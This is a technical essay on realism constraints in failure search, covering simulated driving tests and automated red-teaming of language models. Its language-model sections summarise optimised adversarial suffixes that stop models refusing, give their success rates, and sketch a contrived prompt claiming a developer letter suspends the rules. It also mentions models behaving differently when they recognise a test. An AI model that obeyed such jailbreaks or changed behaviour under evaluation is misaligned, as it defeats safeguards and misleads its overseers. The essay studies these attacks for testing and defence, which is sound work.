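# Realism constraints on failures found by search in driving tests and language model attacks

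## Searching for failures, and the ways a found failure can be unrealistic

Failure search is an automated way to find inputs that make a system, called the system under test, fail. Engineers run it on driving software in simulators, where it is often called falsification, and on language models, where it is usually called automated red-teaming. Its attraction is speed. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) repeats an estimate that automated vehicles would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they are 20% safer than human drivers, while a search can produce hundreds of crashes in a few days of computing. But many of those failures look irrelevant to real use. Researchers respond with realism constraints, which are rules, penalties or filters that restrict the search to inputs they judge realistic. The meaning of "realistic" varies from paper to paper.

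*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulated a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. The search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the cars' sensors, and it counted a failure whenever the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the car behind. It returned 25 failures, the most it could return. Pedestrians caused all 25, typically by moving up to a lead car that had already stopped well short of the crosswalk, a "collision" that no braking policy can prevent.

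Language models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an optimiser chooses and an attacker appends to a request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested defences against 20-token suffixes, which they built with a method that Zou and colleagues had published the same year. The optimiser altered the string over 500 steps until the model stopped refusing. The resulting suffixes are usually gibberish. Harmful requests with such a suffix succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96% on Guanaco-7B, the two small open chat models used in the optimisation. On models not used in the optimisation, they succeeded 70% of the time for Falcon-7B but only 4% for ChatGLM-6B.

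Other road users rarely try to cause a crash, but some users of a language model do try to break it, and they have no reason to write naturally. Jain and colleagues point out that no human checks the inputs to a language model, so an attacker gains little by making an attack inconspicuous. They prefer to limit a simulated attacker by computing budget and access to the model. Their own attack took 513,000 model evaluations, and attacks of this kind require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Whether a gibberish suffix counts as unrealistic therefore depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The suffix is unrealistic as something a customer might type, but realistic as something a patient attacker might paste in. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) notes that automated red-teaming usually starts from a list of risks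 and attack styles, without asking who is behind the attack.

### The search problem, and three places to put a constraint

A failure search has four parts: the system under test, the inputs the searcher may choose from, a score for each input, and a test that decides from the score whether the system failed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines these parts for lane-keeping software. In its experiments, an input is the shape of a road, the score is the car's greatest distance from the centre line, and the car fails once that distance passes a threshold. The suffix attack has the same parts: its input is the string of tokens, its score is the probability that the model gives to a target phrase supplied by the attacker, and its failure test is whether the model complies.

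Write $x$ for the input, $X$ for the set of inputs the searcher controls, and $S(x)$ for the failure score, with higher values closer to failure. The search is then

$$\max_{x \in X} S(x),$$

and it reports $x$ as a failure if $S(x)$ passes the threshold. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the mirror image, a cost to minimise, and for collisions the common choice of cost is the miss distance, the closest approach between the vehicle and anything else. They also separate the goal of finding any failure from the goals of finding the most likely failure and of estimating how probable failure is. Only the hunt for any failure does without a probability model of the world.

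To add realism, let $U(x)$ measure how unrealistic an input is, in whatever sense the researcher has chosen. It can enter in three ways:

- **Penalty:** maximise $S(x) - \lambda U(x)$, where the researcher sets the weight $\lambda > 0$.
- **Hard limit:** maximise $S(x)$ only over inputs with $U(x) \le \tau$, for some tolerance $\tau$.
- **Filter:** maximise $S(x)$ as before, then discard every failure with $U(x) > \tau$.

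The choice between them changes what the search can find, even when $U$ stays the same, because a large enough gain in $S$ can outweigh a penalty. The survey's version rewards probable disturbances by subtracting $\lambda p(x)$ from the objective it minimizes, where $p(x)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance. The crosswalk search used a similar penalty, since its method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure. But a run that ended without a collision lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian, while an unusual action lost only its statistical distance from a typical one. With those weights, the likelihood term mostly affects which failure the search chooses, and walking up to a stopped car need not involve any unusual acceleration. The search that produced the stock example of an unrealistic crash therefore already had a realism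 constraint, but it applied to a different kind of unrealism.

A hard limit excludes a scenario however high it scores. Lu and colleagues restrict what the other simulated vehicles may do around the ego vehicle, which is the automated vehicle under test. A vehicle ahead of it in the same lane may begin to slow down only if the gap is at least 30 metres, a vehicle behind may not accelerate beyond the ego vehicle's speed, and all of them must obey traffic lights. With these limits, the share of reported violations caused by the driving software was on average 125% higher than with four earlier methods. But real drivers run red lights, and Lu and colleagues hold that driving software should behave safely around rule-breakers whenever a collision can be avoided. Banning the other vehicles from running red lights therefore removes cases that their own standard would keep, along with those where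 a collision is unavoidable.

A filter sorts the results of a search without changing the search itself, so it is easy to add but sometimes useless. If an engineer had filtered the 25 crosswalk failures for those the car had caused, none would have remained, and the engineer could have wrongly concluded that the car caused no failures. When Corso and colleagues rewarded the same search for finding failures unlike those it had already found, it found four in which the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely, along with 15 more of the original kind. The same measure can also be used in more than one way. Jain and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, first as a filter on finished attacks and then as a penalty in the attacker's objective.

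### Why the search drifts towards odd inputs

An optimiser satisfies the failure test in the easiest way it can find, and the score seldom distinguishes realistic ways from unrealistic ones. In a driving test, miss distance shrinks by the same amount whether the car approaches the pedestrian or the pedestrian approaches the car. The searcher controls the pedestrian but not the car, so if the driving software is any good, moving the pedestrian will usually be the easier way to reduce the distance. In a language model attack that searches for a suffix, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about $10^{89}$ strings of 20 tokens. Hardly any of these are sentences, and the score does not reward grammar, so the best string the optimiser finds is unlikely to be English.

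Something other than a weakness in the system often causes the failures a search finds. In driving tests, the cause is commonly the other road users. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which a search generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, and manual diagnosis traced every one to the other vehicles. Their examples of such violations include a car that hits the stopped ego vehicle from behind, and one that speeds through a red light into an ego vehicle crossing on green.

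The simulator can also make a failure unrealistic. Sorokin and colleagues ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road, with the same three curves, in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. They call a failure valid if it recurs in all three simulators, and on average only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were valid. Agreement among simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with a real road, since all three might share an error, but disagreement is a good reason to doubt a failure. They also compared applying a constraint after the search with applying it during the search. An earlier method ran separate searches in two simulators and merged the results afterwards, and 65% of its failures were valid. Scoring every road in both simulators during the search raised that share only slightly, to 70%, but found up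 to 3.4 times as many valid failures on average, although with one pair of simulators the older method found its first valid failure sooner.

Searches for language model failures use a judge, usually a classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, but have no simulator in this sense. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a prompt generator to make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. Their judge was a set of classifiers trained on about 11,500 claims, each labelled true or false. The classifiers labelled 61% of the model's ordinary statements false, compared with 95% of its replies to the generated prompts. The search had succeeded by its own score, but when the researchers read the replies, they found no apparent tendency to state falsehoods. The text was mostly toxic or violent and made no claim that could be true or false, but the classifiers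 had only those two labels to choose from.

They then had people label 20,000 of the model's statements, with "neither" as a third option, and trained new classifiers on those labels. The share of replies classified as false rose from 30% to 74%, and the replies resembled political misinformation about Republicans, Democrats and Russia. This looks much more like the intended failure, though the 74% again comes from the classifiers themselves. The prompts were still clumsy, repeating words and phrases for no apparent reason.

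Once a search finds an easy way to produce failures, it tends to keep using it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the standing drawback of falsification, which tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *From Conflicts to Collisions*, a 2026 driving paper, likewise reports that an established search tool found collisions of limited variety over 100 consecutive steps. When Casper and colleagues removed the diversity term from the reward, their generator produced the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. Diversity terms counter this repetition and can indirectly reveal relevant failures, as they did at the crosswalk, but they don't require failures to be realistic. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large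 Language Models* (2025) explicitly treats red-teaming as a search constrained by diversity, coverage and budget, but a prompt that nobody would ever write can satisfy all three constraints.

### Eight senses of "unrealistic"

People who complain about unrealistic failures conflate several defects. The table separates eight of them and gives an example of each from both fields. Most of the examples are invented.

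| Sense | Driving | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | A car appears in the lane out of nowhere | A change to the numbers inside the model that no typed text could produce |
| Improbable | A sensor fault, black ice and a running child coincide within one second | A request switches between four languages in mid-sentence |
| Unavoidable | A car cuts in so close that full braking cannot prevent contact | The judge counts both answering and refusing as failures |
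| Not the system's fault | A driver hits the stopped ego vehicle from behind | A user asks for a faithful summary of a text with a wrong date, and the judge records a falsehood |
| Unreadable | A pattern of sensor noise matches no event that an engineer could name | A suffix of 20 gibberish tokens |
| Leading | Temporary lane markings steer every car into oncoming traffic | A prompt breaks off halfway through an insult for the model to complete |
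| Recognisable as a test | A vision system could tell the rendered street from camera footage | The evidence in an email thread is so convenient that the model remarks on being tested |
| Never met in deployment | A mountain pass, for a shuttle that only circles an airport | A military targeting request, for a model that only answers a bank's customers |

Some of the ways a found failure can be unrealistic depend only on the input, which may be unreadable, for example. Others also depend on the system being tested. A failure is avoidable only if some other behaviour by the system would have prevented it, and the system is at fault only if it broke some rule beforehand. Whether an input is recognisable as a test also depends on the system, because a language model that notices the test may behave differently from one that does not, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Deployment, meaning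 use by actual users or on actual roads, differs between products, so the same prompt can be out of place for a bank's model and routine for another.

A failure can be realistic in one sense but not in another. For example, a horse might be standing in a city street, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second, the speed at which the lead car in the crosswalk experiment starts. If the car reacts after one second and then brakes at 0.7 g, it covers about 11 metres before braking and 9 metres while braking, and stops about 20 metres short of the horse. A naturalness prior, a probability model fitted to ordinary traffic, would rate the horse as very unlikely and steer the search away from it, yet a car that hit the horse would have a serious defect. Conversely, rear-end collisions at red lights are common, but the stationary car in front can do nothing to avoid them.

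For language models, readability is the sense of realism most often used as a proxy for the others, but a readable prompt can still be contrived. For example, a polished message might come from a night-shift pharmacist who has lost the manual, cannot reach any colleagues, has four minutes to act, and has a letter from the model's developer suspending the usual rules. A perplexity filter would probably let it through because every sentence is ordinary English, yet the situation seems arranged to produce the failure. The same filter might well reject a crash log pasted into a chat window, although programmers paste them in every day.

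## Aggressive simulated road users and priors learned from traffic

A simulated car's manoeuvre is physically feasible if a real vehicle could perform it, which rules out sliding sideways, turning on the spot or braking harder than the tyres allow. It is behaviourally plausible if real drivers would at least sometimes do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a car is travelling alongside the ego vehicle, 1.5 metres away. If it accelerates towards the ego vehicle at 1 m/s², about the sideways acceleration passengers feel in an ordinary bend, the two collide in roughly 1.7 seconds. No reasonable limit on steering or acceleration would exclude this manoeuvre, but drivers hardly ever do it on purpose. It would be quite plausible if a dog had just run into the other car's lane. An engineer can therefore judge feasibility with a model of the vehicle, but needs a model of how people drive,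 given the road and surrounding traffic, to judge plausibility.

### AdvSim: physical limits without a model of drivers

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searches for failures under a mainly physical realism constraint. The search starts from a recorded traffic scene and changes the path of a vehicle near the ego vehicle. The path follows the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one fixed wheel and one steered wheel, so that the car's position follows from its speed and steering. At each time step, the search can adjust the vehicle's acceleration and the path's curvature within set bounds. It can also change the vehicle's starting state.

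Before searching, AdvSim samples a set of paths that obey this model. It keeps only those that avoid all other road users and the path that the human driver of the recording car took. Whenever the search proposes a path, AdvSim replaces it with the nearest path in the set. This enforces a hard limit by correcting paths that violate it instead of rejecting them. Since the human driver's path stays clear, every scenario leaves the ego vehicle at least one way to avoid the attacker.

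AdvSim then recomputes what the car's laser scanner would have recorded, so the test covers both the planner and the software that detects other road users. Wang and colleagues attacked four driving systems, changing one vehicle per scene, and counted the plans that led to a collision within five seconds.

| System | Recorded scenes | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
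| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average collision rate rises from 13.9% to 32.8%, about 2.4 times as high. The paper reports an increase of over 200%, which is more than its own table supports. The test was also open-loop, meaning that the software received one second of sensor data and produced a five-second plan, which the simulator carried out without letting the software react to new data. Between 8.5% and 20.4% of plans ended in a collision even on the unaltered recordings, so a car that kept replanning would probably have avoided some of the crashes on both the unaltered and altered recordings.

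AdvSim's constraint does not require the attacker to behave as a driver would. It may also hinder the search when several vehicles are controlled. Against P3, the collision rate was 33.5% with two attackers but 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding feasible paths for all five in a limited sample.

### STRIVE: a prior learned from recorded traffic

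*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) added a model of how drivers behave. Its system, STRIVE, first learns how traffic moves from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. The traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each vehicle's future motion, such as turning, braking or carrying on, into a list of 32 numbers called a latent vector. The network can also turn any such vector back into motion.

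One part of the network takes the map and the last two seconds of traffic and predicts a normal distribution over each vehicle's latent vector, which serves as the naturalness prior. The farther a vector is from the centre of this distribution, the rarer the driving behaviour it represents in that situation. Another part, the decoder, turns all the vehicles' vectors into six seconds of movement, step by step, so that the vehicles can respond to one another. It passes every acceleration through the kinematic bicycle model, so even a very improbable vector produces physically feasible motion, and the prior is needed only to keep behaviour realistic.

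The search starts from latent vectors that reproduce a recorded scene. Over 200 steps, it adjusts the vectors of all the other vehicles together until one of them hits the ego vehicle, without choosing the attacker in advance. The right adjustment depends on how the ego vehicle would respond, but many planners are ordinary code from which the search cannot compute gradients. STRIVE therefore gives the planner a latent vector too, and keeps adjusting it so that the traffic model imitates the planner's real path. With a planner that reacts to traffic, the imitated path was 1.23 metres from the real one on average, for a car about 4 metres long.

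Each step reduces a sum of several terms. One pulls the other vehicles towards the ego vehicle, mostly whichever vehicle is already closest. If $d_{i,t}$ is the distance in metres between vehicle $i$ and the ego vehicle at time $t$, the pull has the weight

$$\delta_{i,t} = \frac{e^{-d_{i,t}}}{\sum_{j,s} e^{-d_{j,s}}}.$$

Other terms keep the vehicles near their recorded behaviour, on the road and clear of one another. The prior enters as a penalty,

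$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i \log p(z_i \mid c), \qquad \gamma_i = 1 - \sum_t \delta_{i,t},$$

where $z_i$ is the latent vector of vehicle $i$, $c$ is the past traffic and the map, and $N$ is the number of other vehicles. In effect, each vehicle has its own penalty weight $\lambda$, which shrinks as the vehicle becomes the likely attacker.

Suppose that one vehicle comes within 2 metres of the ego vehicle and another within 5 metres, and that all other vehicles and moments are negligible. The nearer vehicle then receives about 95% of the pull, so its penalty weight $\gamma$ is about 0.05, while the other's is about 0.95. The implementation adds a floor, so the weight ranges from 0.005 for a vehicle that receives all of the pull to 1 for a vehicle that receives none, a ratio of 200 to 1. With the floor, the penalty in this example is about 18 times as strong for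 the farther vehicle as for the nearer one.

### Why the attacker escapes the prior

Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty because their training recordings contained no collisions, and a strong penalty on every vehicle made it difficult to get any of them to hit the planner. This is a problem for a method meant to generate plausible traffic, because the vehicle that causes the crash is the one the prior constrains least. Its behavior may be very rare among real drivers, even if the surrounding vehicles drive realistically.

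They also tested how much the relaxation matters by comparing two versions of the search, both without the term for staying near recorded behaviour. With the relaxed weight, 34.6% of scenes ended in a collision, compared with 30.5% with equal weights for all vehicles. The attacker's average negative log-likelihood, which rises as its behaviour becomes less probable under the traffic model, was 611.6 with the relaxed weight and 110.4 with equal weights. Equal weights therefore lowered the collision rate by about four percentage points, which is less than one might expect from a prior learned from data without crashes. A heavier penalty might have lowered it further.

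The attacker's visible driving changed much less than its likelihood score. Its average acceleration fell from 1.40 to 1.34 m/s², and the distance from its path to the most similar recorded path fell from 1.02 to 0.97 metres. These averages are not strictly comparable because each version produced its own set of crashes. Still, they suggest that driving can become much more likely under the traffic model with little change that an observer would notice.

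The prior does seem to help compared with using no model of drivers. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a baseline similar to AdvSim. The baseline chose one attacker in advance and optimised its accelerations directly. On 139 scenes in which both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and ran into non-drivable areas less often (10.8% against 16.5%). They also scored far better on likelihood, but that comparison is circular because the scores came from STRIVE's own traffic model.

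### The search for a safe path, and the retuned planner

A plausible attack may still be impossible for the ego vehicle to avoid, for example if several cars squeeze it at once. STRIVE therefore runs a second optimisation on every crash it finds. It keeps the other vehicles on their attacking paths and adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector to look for a path that avoids every collision and stays likely under the prior. It follows the ego vehicle for eight seconds instead of six, so that a path that merely postpones the crash does not count as safe. If the optimisation finds no such path, STRIVE discards the scenario.

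The main target was a rule-based planner that replans five times a second but can only follow its lane. Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 recorded sequences and kept fewer than 500 in which a collision seemed achievable. The planner collided in 1.2% of these scenes before the search modified them and in 27.4% afterwards. The second optimisation found a safe path for 86.8% of the crashes in the modified scenes. The search caused collisions in 43.7% of scenes when the planner replayed the recorded human path, and the second optimisation found a safe path for 82.4% of those.

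The filter makes errors in both directions. It is given the whole attack in advance, so it can count a crash as avoidable when the solution requires acting before any driver could know a crash was coming. In one case, the solution was not to enter the roundabout. The filter also rejects some avoidable crashes. When Rempe and colleagues tried many settings of the rule-based planner on scenes where the filter had found no solution, an average of 11.8% of the settings avoided the collision, compared with 29.8% on scenes with a solution.

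They then used the failures to improve the planner by choosing among 432 combinations of settings such as maximum speed and tolerated collision risk. The table gives collision rates on held-out scenes. It includes only generated scenes in which the planner could avoid a collision with at least one of the combinations.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% |
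| Tuned on both kinds together | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for dangerous moments | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Tuning on both kinds of scene made ordinary driving worse and raised the average speed of the remaining collisions in the generated scenes from 10.5 to 13.9 metres per second. The third planner used a neural network to recognise dangerous situations and switch settings, which cut collisions in the generated scenes by 14.3 percentage points without worsening performance in ordinary ones. Most of the head-on collisions used for tuning happened under every combination of settings, because the planner could not leave its lane. That limitation is a defect even if the oncoming cars that revealed it behaved oddly.

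Wang and colleagues also used AdvSim's attacks in training. After they retrained P3 with them, its collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% on attacked scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% on ordinary scenes. However, training on difficult recorded scenes alone lowered the rate on ordinary scenes to 7.0%, so the improvement in ordinary driving did not depend on simulated attackers.

### How later work measures plausibility

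Researchers comparing searches need measures that don't come from the prior of one of them. In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared their own method with AdvSim, STRIVE and an earlier method based on Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of past trials to choose the next one. Their method edits a scene step by step and can add vehicles or obstacles as well as change paths. They made histograms of speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for generated and recorded traffic, and measured how far each pair diverged, with zero meaning identical histograms. They also counted traffic-rule violations, such as driving off the road.

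| Method | Collision rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence | Jerk divergence | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 1.1% | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 8.4% |
| AdvSim | 3.7% | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 5.7% |
| STRIVE | 4.3% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 2.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 7.8% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.6% |

Both methods with a prior learned from traffic produced more natural motion and more collisions, so in this comparison greater realism did not mean finding fewer failures. Liu and colleagues claim that their method did best on every plausibility measure, but STRIVE did slightly better on acceleration. The collision rates are much lower than those of AdvSim and STRIVE in their original tests, partly because Liu and colleagues used different planners and recordings and did not preselect promising scenes for STRIVE.

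Histograms of motion do not record where other cars are, so they can miss dangerous driving, such as a lane change at ordinary speed and acceleration three metres in front of a truck. A histogram that pools every vehicle in a scene will also barely change if a single attacker drives recklessly, which STRIVE's relaxed penalty allows.

In *AuthSim*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded which vehicle ran into which. For lane changes, they also recorded how far ahead the other car was when it crossed the line and how long after that the collision occurred. AuthSim has no learned prior. It rewards the attacker mainly for entering a zone ahead of the ego vehicle where the ego vehicle could still avoid contact by braking promptly and hard. Yang and colleagues set the zone weights by hand because they judged that measuring real drivers' positions in such detail would cost too much.

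The AuthSim paper reports results from 1,000 simulated highway scenarios for each of five methods. With AuthSim, the ego vehicle ran into the other car in 94.1% of collisions, compared with 60.4% to 76.6% for the other methods. In the remaining collisions, the other car drove into the ego vehicle. AuthSim's attackers also cut in at a greater average distance (7.22 metres, against 4.63 to 6.86) and left more time before impact (0.75 seconds, against 0.49 to 0.63). The paper reports the gain in time as 27%, but that is relative to a method that left 0.59 seconds. Relative to the method that left 0.63 seconds, the gain is 19%.

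Even with 0.75 seconds, the ego vehicle would slow by only 1.8 metres per second before the impact if it reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 4 m/s², as the paper assumes. AuthSim's cut-ins are less extreme than its competitors', but many human drivers would probably have crashed too.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods, including its own, on several measures. Its method uses a language model to choose a type of collision and one vehicle to cause it, then selects among candidate paths. In the tests against a learned driving policy, no method was best on every measure. KING matched natural driving most closely in acceleration and turning, but its distance from natural driving on speed was 259, while every other method stayed below 14. KG-ASG came closest on speed and never crossed a line illegally, but ranked sixth on acceleration. The competitors' figures come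 from other papers, so small differences in rank mean little.

A more informative experiment in the same study tested KG-ASG alone. With no constraints, 96.2% of its attacks succeeded, and 58.8% of them broke the acceleration limits. When the vehicles had to obey road rules, that share rose to 89.8%, apparently because the search could no longer use illegal routes and found more violent manoeuvres on legal ones. This is a small example of how a constraint on one kind of unrealism can make another kind worse. With both road rules and physical limits, 92.4% of attacks still succeeded and violations of the acceleration limits fell to 13.0%, which is surprisingly high given that the paper describes its physical limits as a hard gate.

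### Rare conduct and the Tempe crash

The main objection to learned priors is that they penalise the conduct that causes crashes. They assign a low probability to drivers who fall asleep, reverse out of driveways without looking or enter motorways in the wrong direction, as they do to a horse in a city street. Sometimes the probability is low because such conduct really is rare.

In other cases there is too little data to give a meaningful rating. Liu and colleagues used over 300,000 recorded five-second scenes, or roughly 420 hours. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 hours of such recordings has about a 4% chance of appearing in that dataset. Perplexity filters can have similar trouble with a pasted crash log.

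Rempe and colleagues report an example of this in STRIVE. The search had difficulty making a parked car pull out into traffic because the training data seldom showed this manoeuvre, though they accept that it is realistic. They may have made the problem worse by removing frames in which a vehicle was largely in a car park or off the drivable road.

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder test of the objection. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the human safety operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched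 between other labels, such as vehicle and bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path.

People cross between crosswalks every day, as the Tempe pedestrian did, so her crossing would be uncommon at most under a prior fitted to plenty of pedestrian traffic, and the search could still find it under a moderate penalty. STRIVE would have missed her for other reasons. Its main experiments model only cars and trucks, although a small demonstration used pedestrians and cyclists as attackers. It also gives the planner every road user's exact position, whereas the Tempe software failed to recognise what it had detected.

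The Tempe crash therefore supports a narrower objection than the usual one: a realism constraint is most dangerous when its prior has the same gap as the software. If testers had shared the designers' assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks, or had fitted a prior to data in which pedestrians always did, the search would have avoided the situation the software was unprepared for. The constraint would then have made the test results look better.

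Defenders of priors reply that a search without one returns mostly deliberate ramming. The 240-hour search in which other vehicles caused all 1,109 violations is consistent with this. Yang and colleagues' counts support it less, since the other car drove into the ego vehicle in only 23% to 40% of the collisions that the comparison methods produced. The 40% came from a method that takes its traffic from recorded natural driving and then makes attacks more frequent, so using real traffic does not guarantee that a search avoids ramming. However, counting who hit whom understates hostile driving. Cutting in half a second before the impact may be just as malicious as ramming, but it is counted as the ego vehicle hitting the other car.

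Rempe and colleagues' results also suggest that "mostly" is too strong. For their comparison method without a traffic prior, the second optimisation found a safe path in 73.4% of the crashes, against 83.5% for STRIVE on the same scenes. When they removed only the prior penalty from STRIVE, the collision rate hardly changed (from 27.4% to 27.2%) and the share with a safe path fell only from 86.8% to 83.9%. Much of the realism seems to come from starting with a real scene and moving vehicles through a decoder that has learned from traffic, and less from the penalty on improbable behaviour. Testers could therefore weaken the penalty in some runs and record the likelihood the model assigns to the attacker's behaviour beside each failure, so that an engineer would see the parked car pulling out and also see that it is very unlikely under the model.

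## Unavoidable collisions and the test of whether a safe response existed

A simulated driver can behave like a real one and still cause a crash that the ego vehicle could not have prevented. Engineers usually want to set such crashes aside, because no improvement to the planner would remove them. To do so, they need to test whether the ego vehicle had a safe response. The result depends on who the test assumes is driving the ego vehicle, when that driver can start to respond, and what the driver knows.

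Suppose a crash happens at time $t_c$. Let $\Pi$ be a set of alternative drivers, let $\rho$ be the number of seconds before the crash at which one of them takes over, and let $I$ be the information they may use. The crash is an avoidable failure, relative to these choices, if

$$\exists\, \pi \in \Pi_I \ \text{ such that } \pi, \text{ driving from } t_c - \rho, \text{ has no collision.}$$

The set might contain every sequence of steering and braking that the tyres allow (a perfect driver), one model of a competent human, or a second planner. Adding drivers or information can make more crashes avoidable, never fewer. Starting earlier never hurts a perfect driver, who could copy the ego vehicle until the later moment and then act. It may not help an actual planner, which can get into a new dangerous situation in the extra time.

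### One obstacle, several verdicts

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simple distance rule. They sample the ego vehicle's state during the last two seconds before a collision. The collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the car has at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeds

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5,$$

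where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is 6.5 m/s² of braking and 1.5 metres is a safety margin.

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the rule requires 18.8 metres, which includes no time to react. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking travels another 11.25 metres first and needs 28.6 metres in total, even without the margin. If an obstacle appears 22 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the rule classifies the collision as avoidable, but this driver hits the obstacle at about 9.2 m/s. With the same brakes, the driver would have to react within 0.31 seconds to stop in time.

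UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, and its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g. From 15 m/s, it needs about 36.5 metres to stop, even though its full braking is harder than the *Teach-to-Crash* rule assumes.

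The regulation's original requirement for cut-ins is more demanding. When a slower vehicle enters the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so the requirement specifies what the system could have known as well as how hard it could brake.

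Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its software with a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON responds sooner the faster evidence of a conflict builds up, following a model fitted to human responses in real traffic conflicts. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), NIEON prevented 62.5% of the simulated crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. In at least 12.5% of the crashes, Waymo's software therefore avoided a collision that NIEON did not. A developer who discarded every crash that NIEON could not prevent would ignore failures that might be fixable.

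A standard based on human drivers suits a regulator deciding what to require of a product, but an engineer looking for defects has more reason to use the vehicle's physical limits, because a machine need not react as slowly as a human.

### How the distance rule classified crashes

*Teach-to-Crash* also shows that the share of avoidable crashes is sensitive to the setup. One language model proposes movements for two cars around the ego vehicle on a simulated highway, and a more capable one advises it when progress stalls. The first model is instructed, but not forced, to prefer avoidable collisions, so avoidability influences the search as well as the labels.

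With the ego vehicle set to drive at 60 mph, ten runs produced 4,093 collisions in 4,493 scenarios. On average, 39.8% of the collisions counted as avoidable, with a spread of 18.2 percentage points between runs. The avoidable share was 80.3% at about 48 mph, and 84.1% when Ghazal and colleagues kept the 60 mph setup but replaced the driving software with a learned controller.

Part of the difference between the two speeds may come from the two-second window. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at a constant $v$ metres per second is $2v$ metres away when the window opens. At 60 mph, that is 53.6 metres and the rule requires 56.8, so the collision is unavoidable unless there is room at the side. At 48 mph, the car is 42.9 metres away and the rule requires only 36.9, so the collision is avoidable. The result changes at about 56 mph. But most of the other cars were probably moving, so this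 calculation cannot explain the whole difference. The crashes found by PAFOT, an older search method that evolves scenarios by trial and selection, were avoidable about 31% of the time at both speeds.

The condition about free space at the side is lenient because it does not check whether the car could reach that space in time. A collision can pass the test because the lane beside the car was empty a tenth of a second before impact. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and describe the label as weak evidence of a correctable fault. Their 40% is best read as the share of collisions that pass this rule, which could be higher or lower than the share a good driver would have avoided.

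### Rerunning the scene with another driver

A more direct test is to rewind the simulation and let something else drive. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) did this at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The other cars followed policies trained by trial and error, with rewards for making progress without colliding. The researchers compared two sets of 50 policies, one chosen for varied behavior and the other made up of similar policies. They ran each set in each scene from 300 starting arrangements, or 15,000 simulations per combination.

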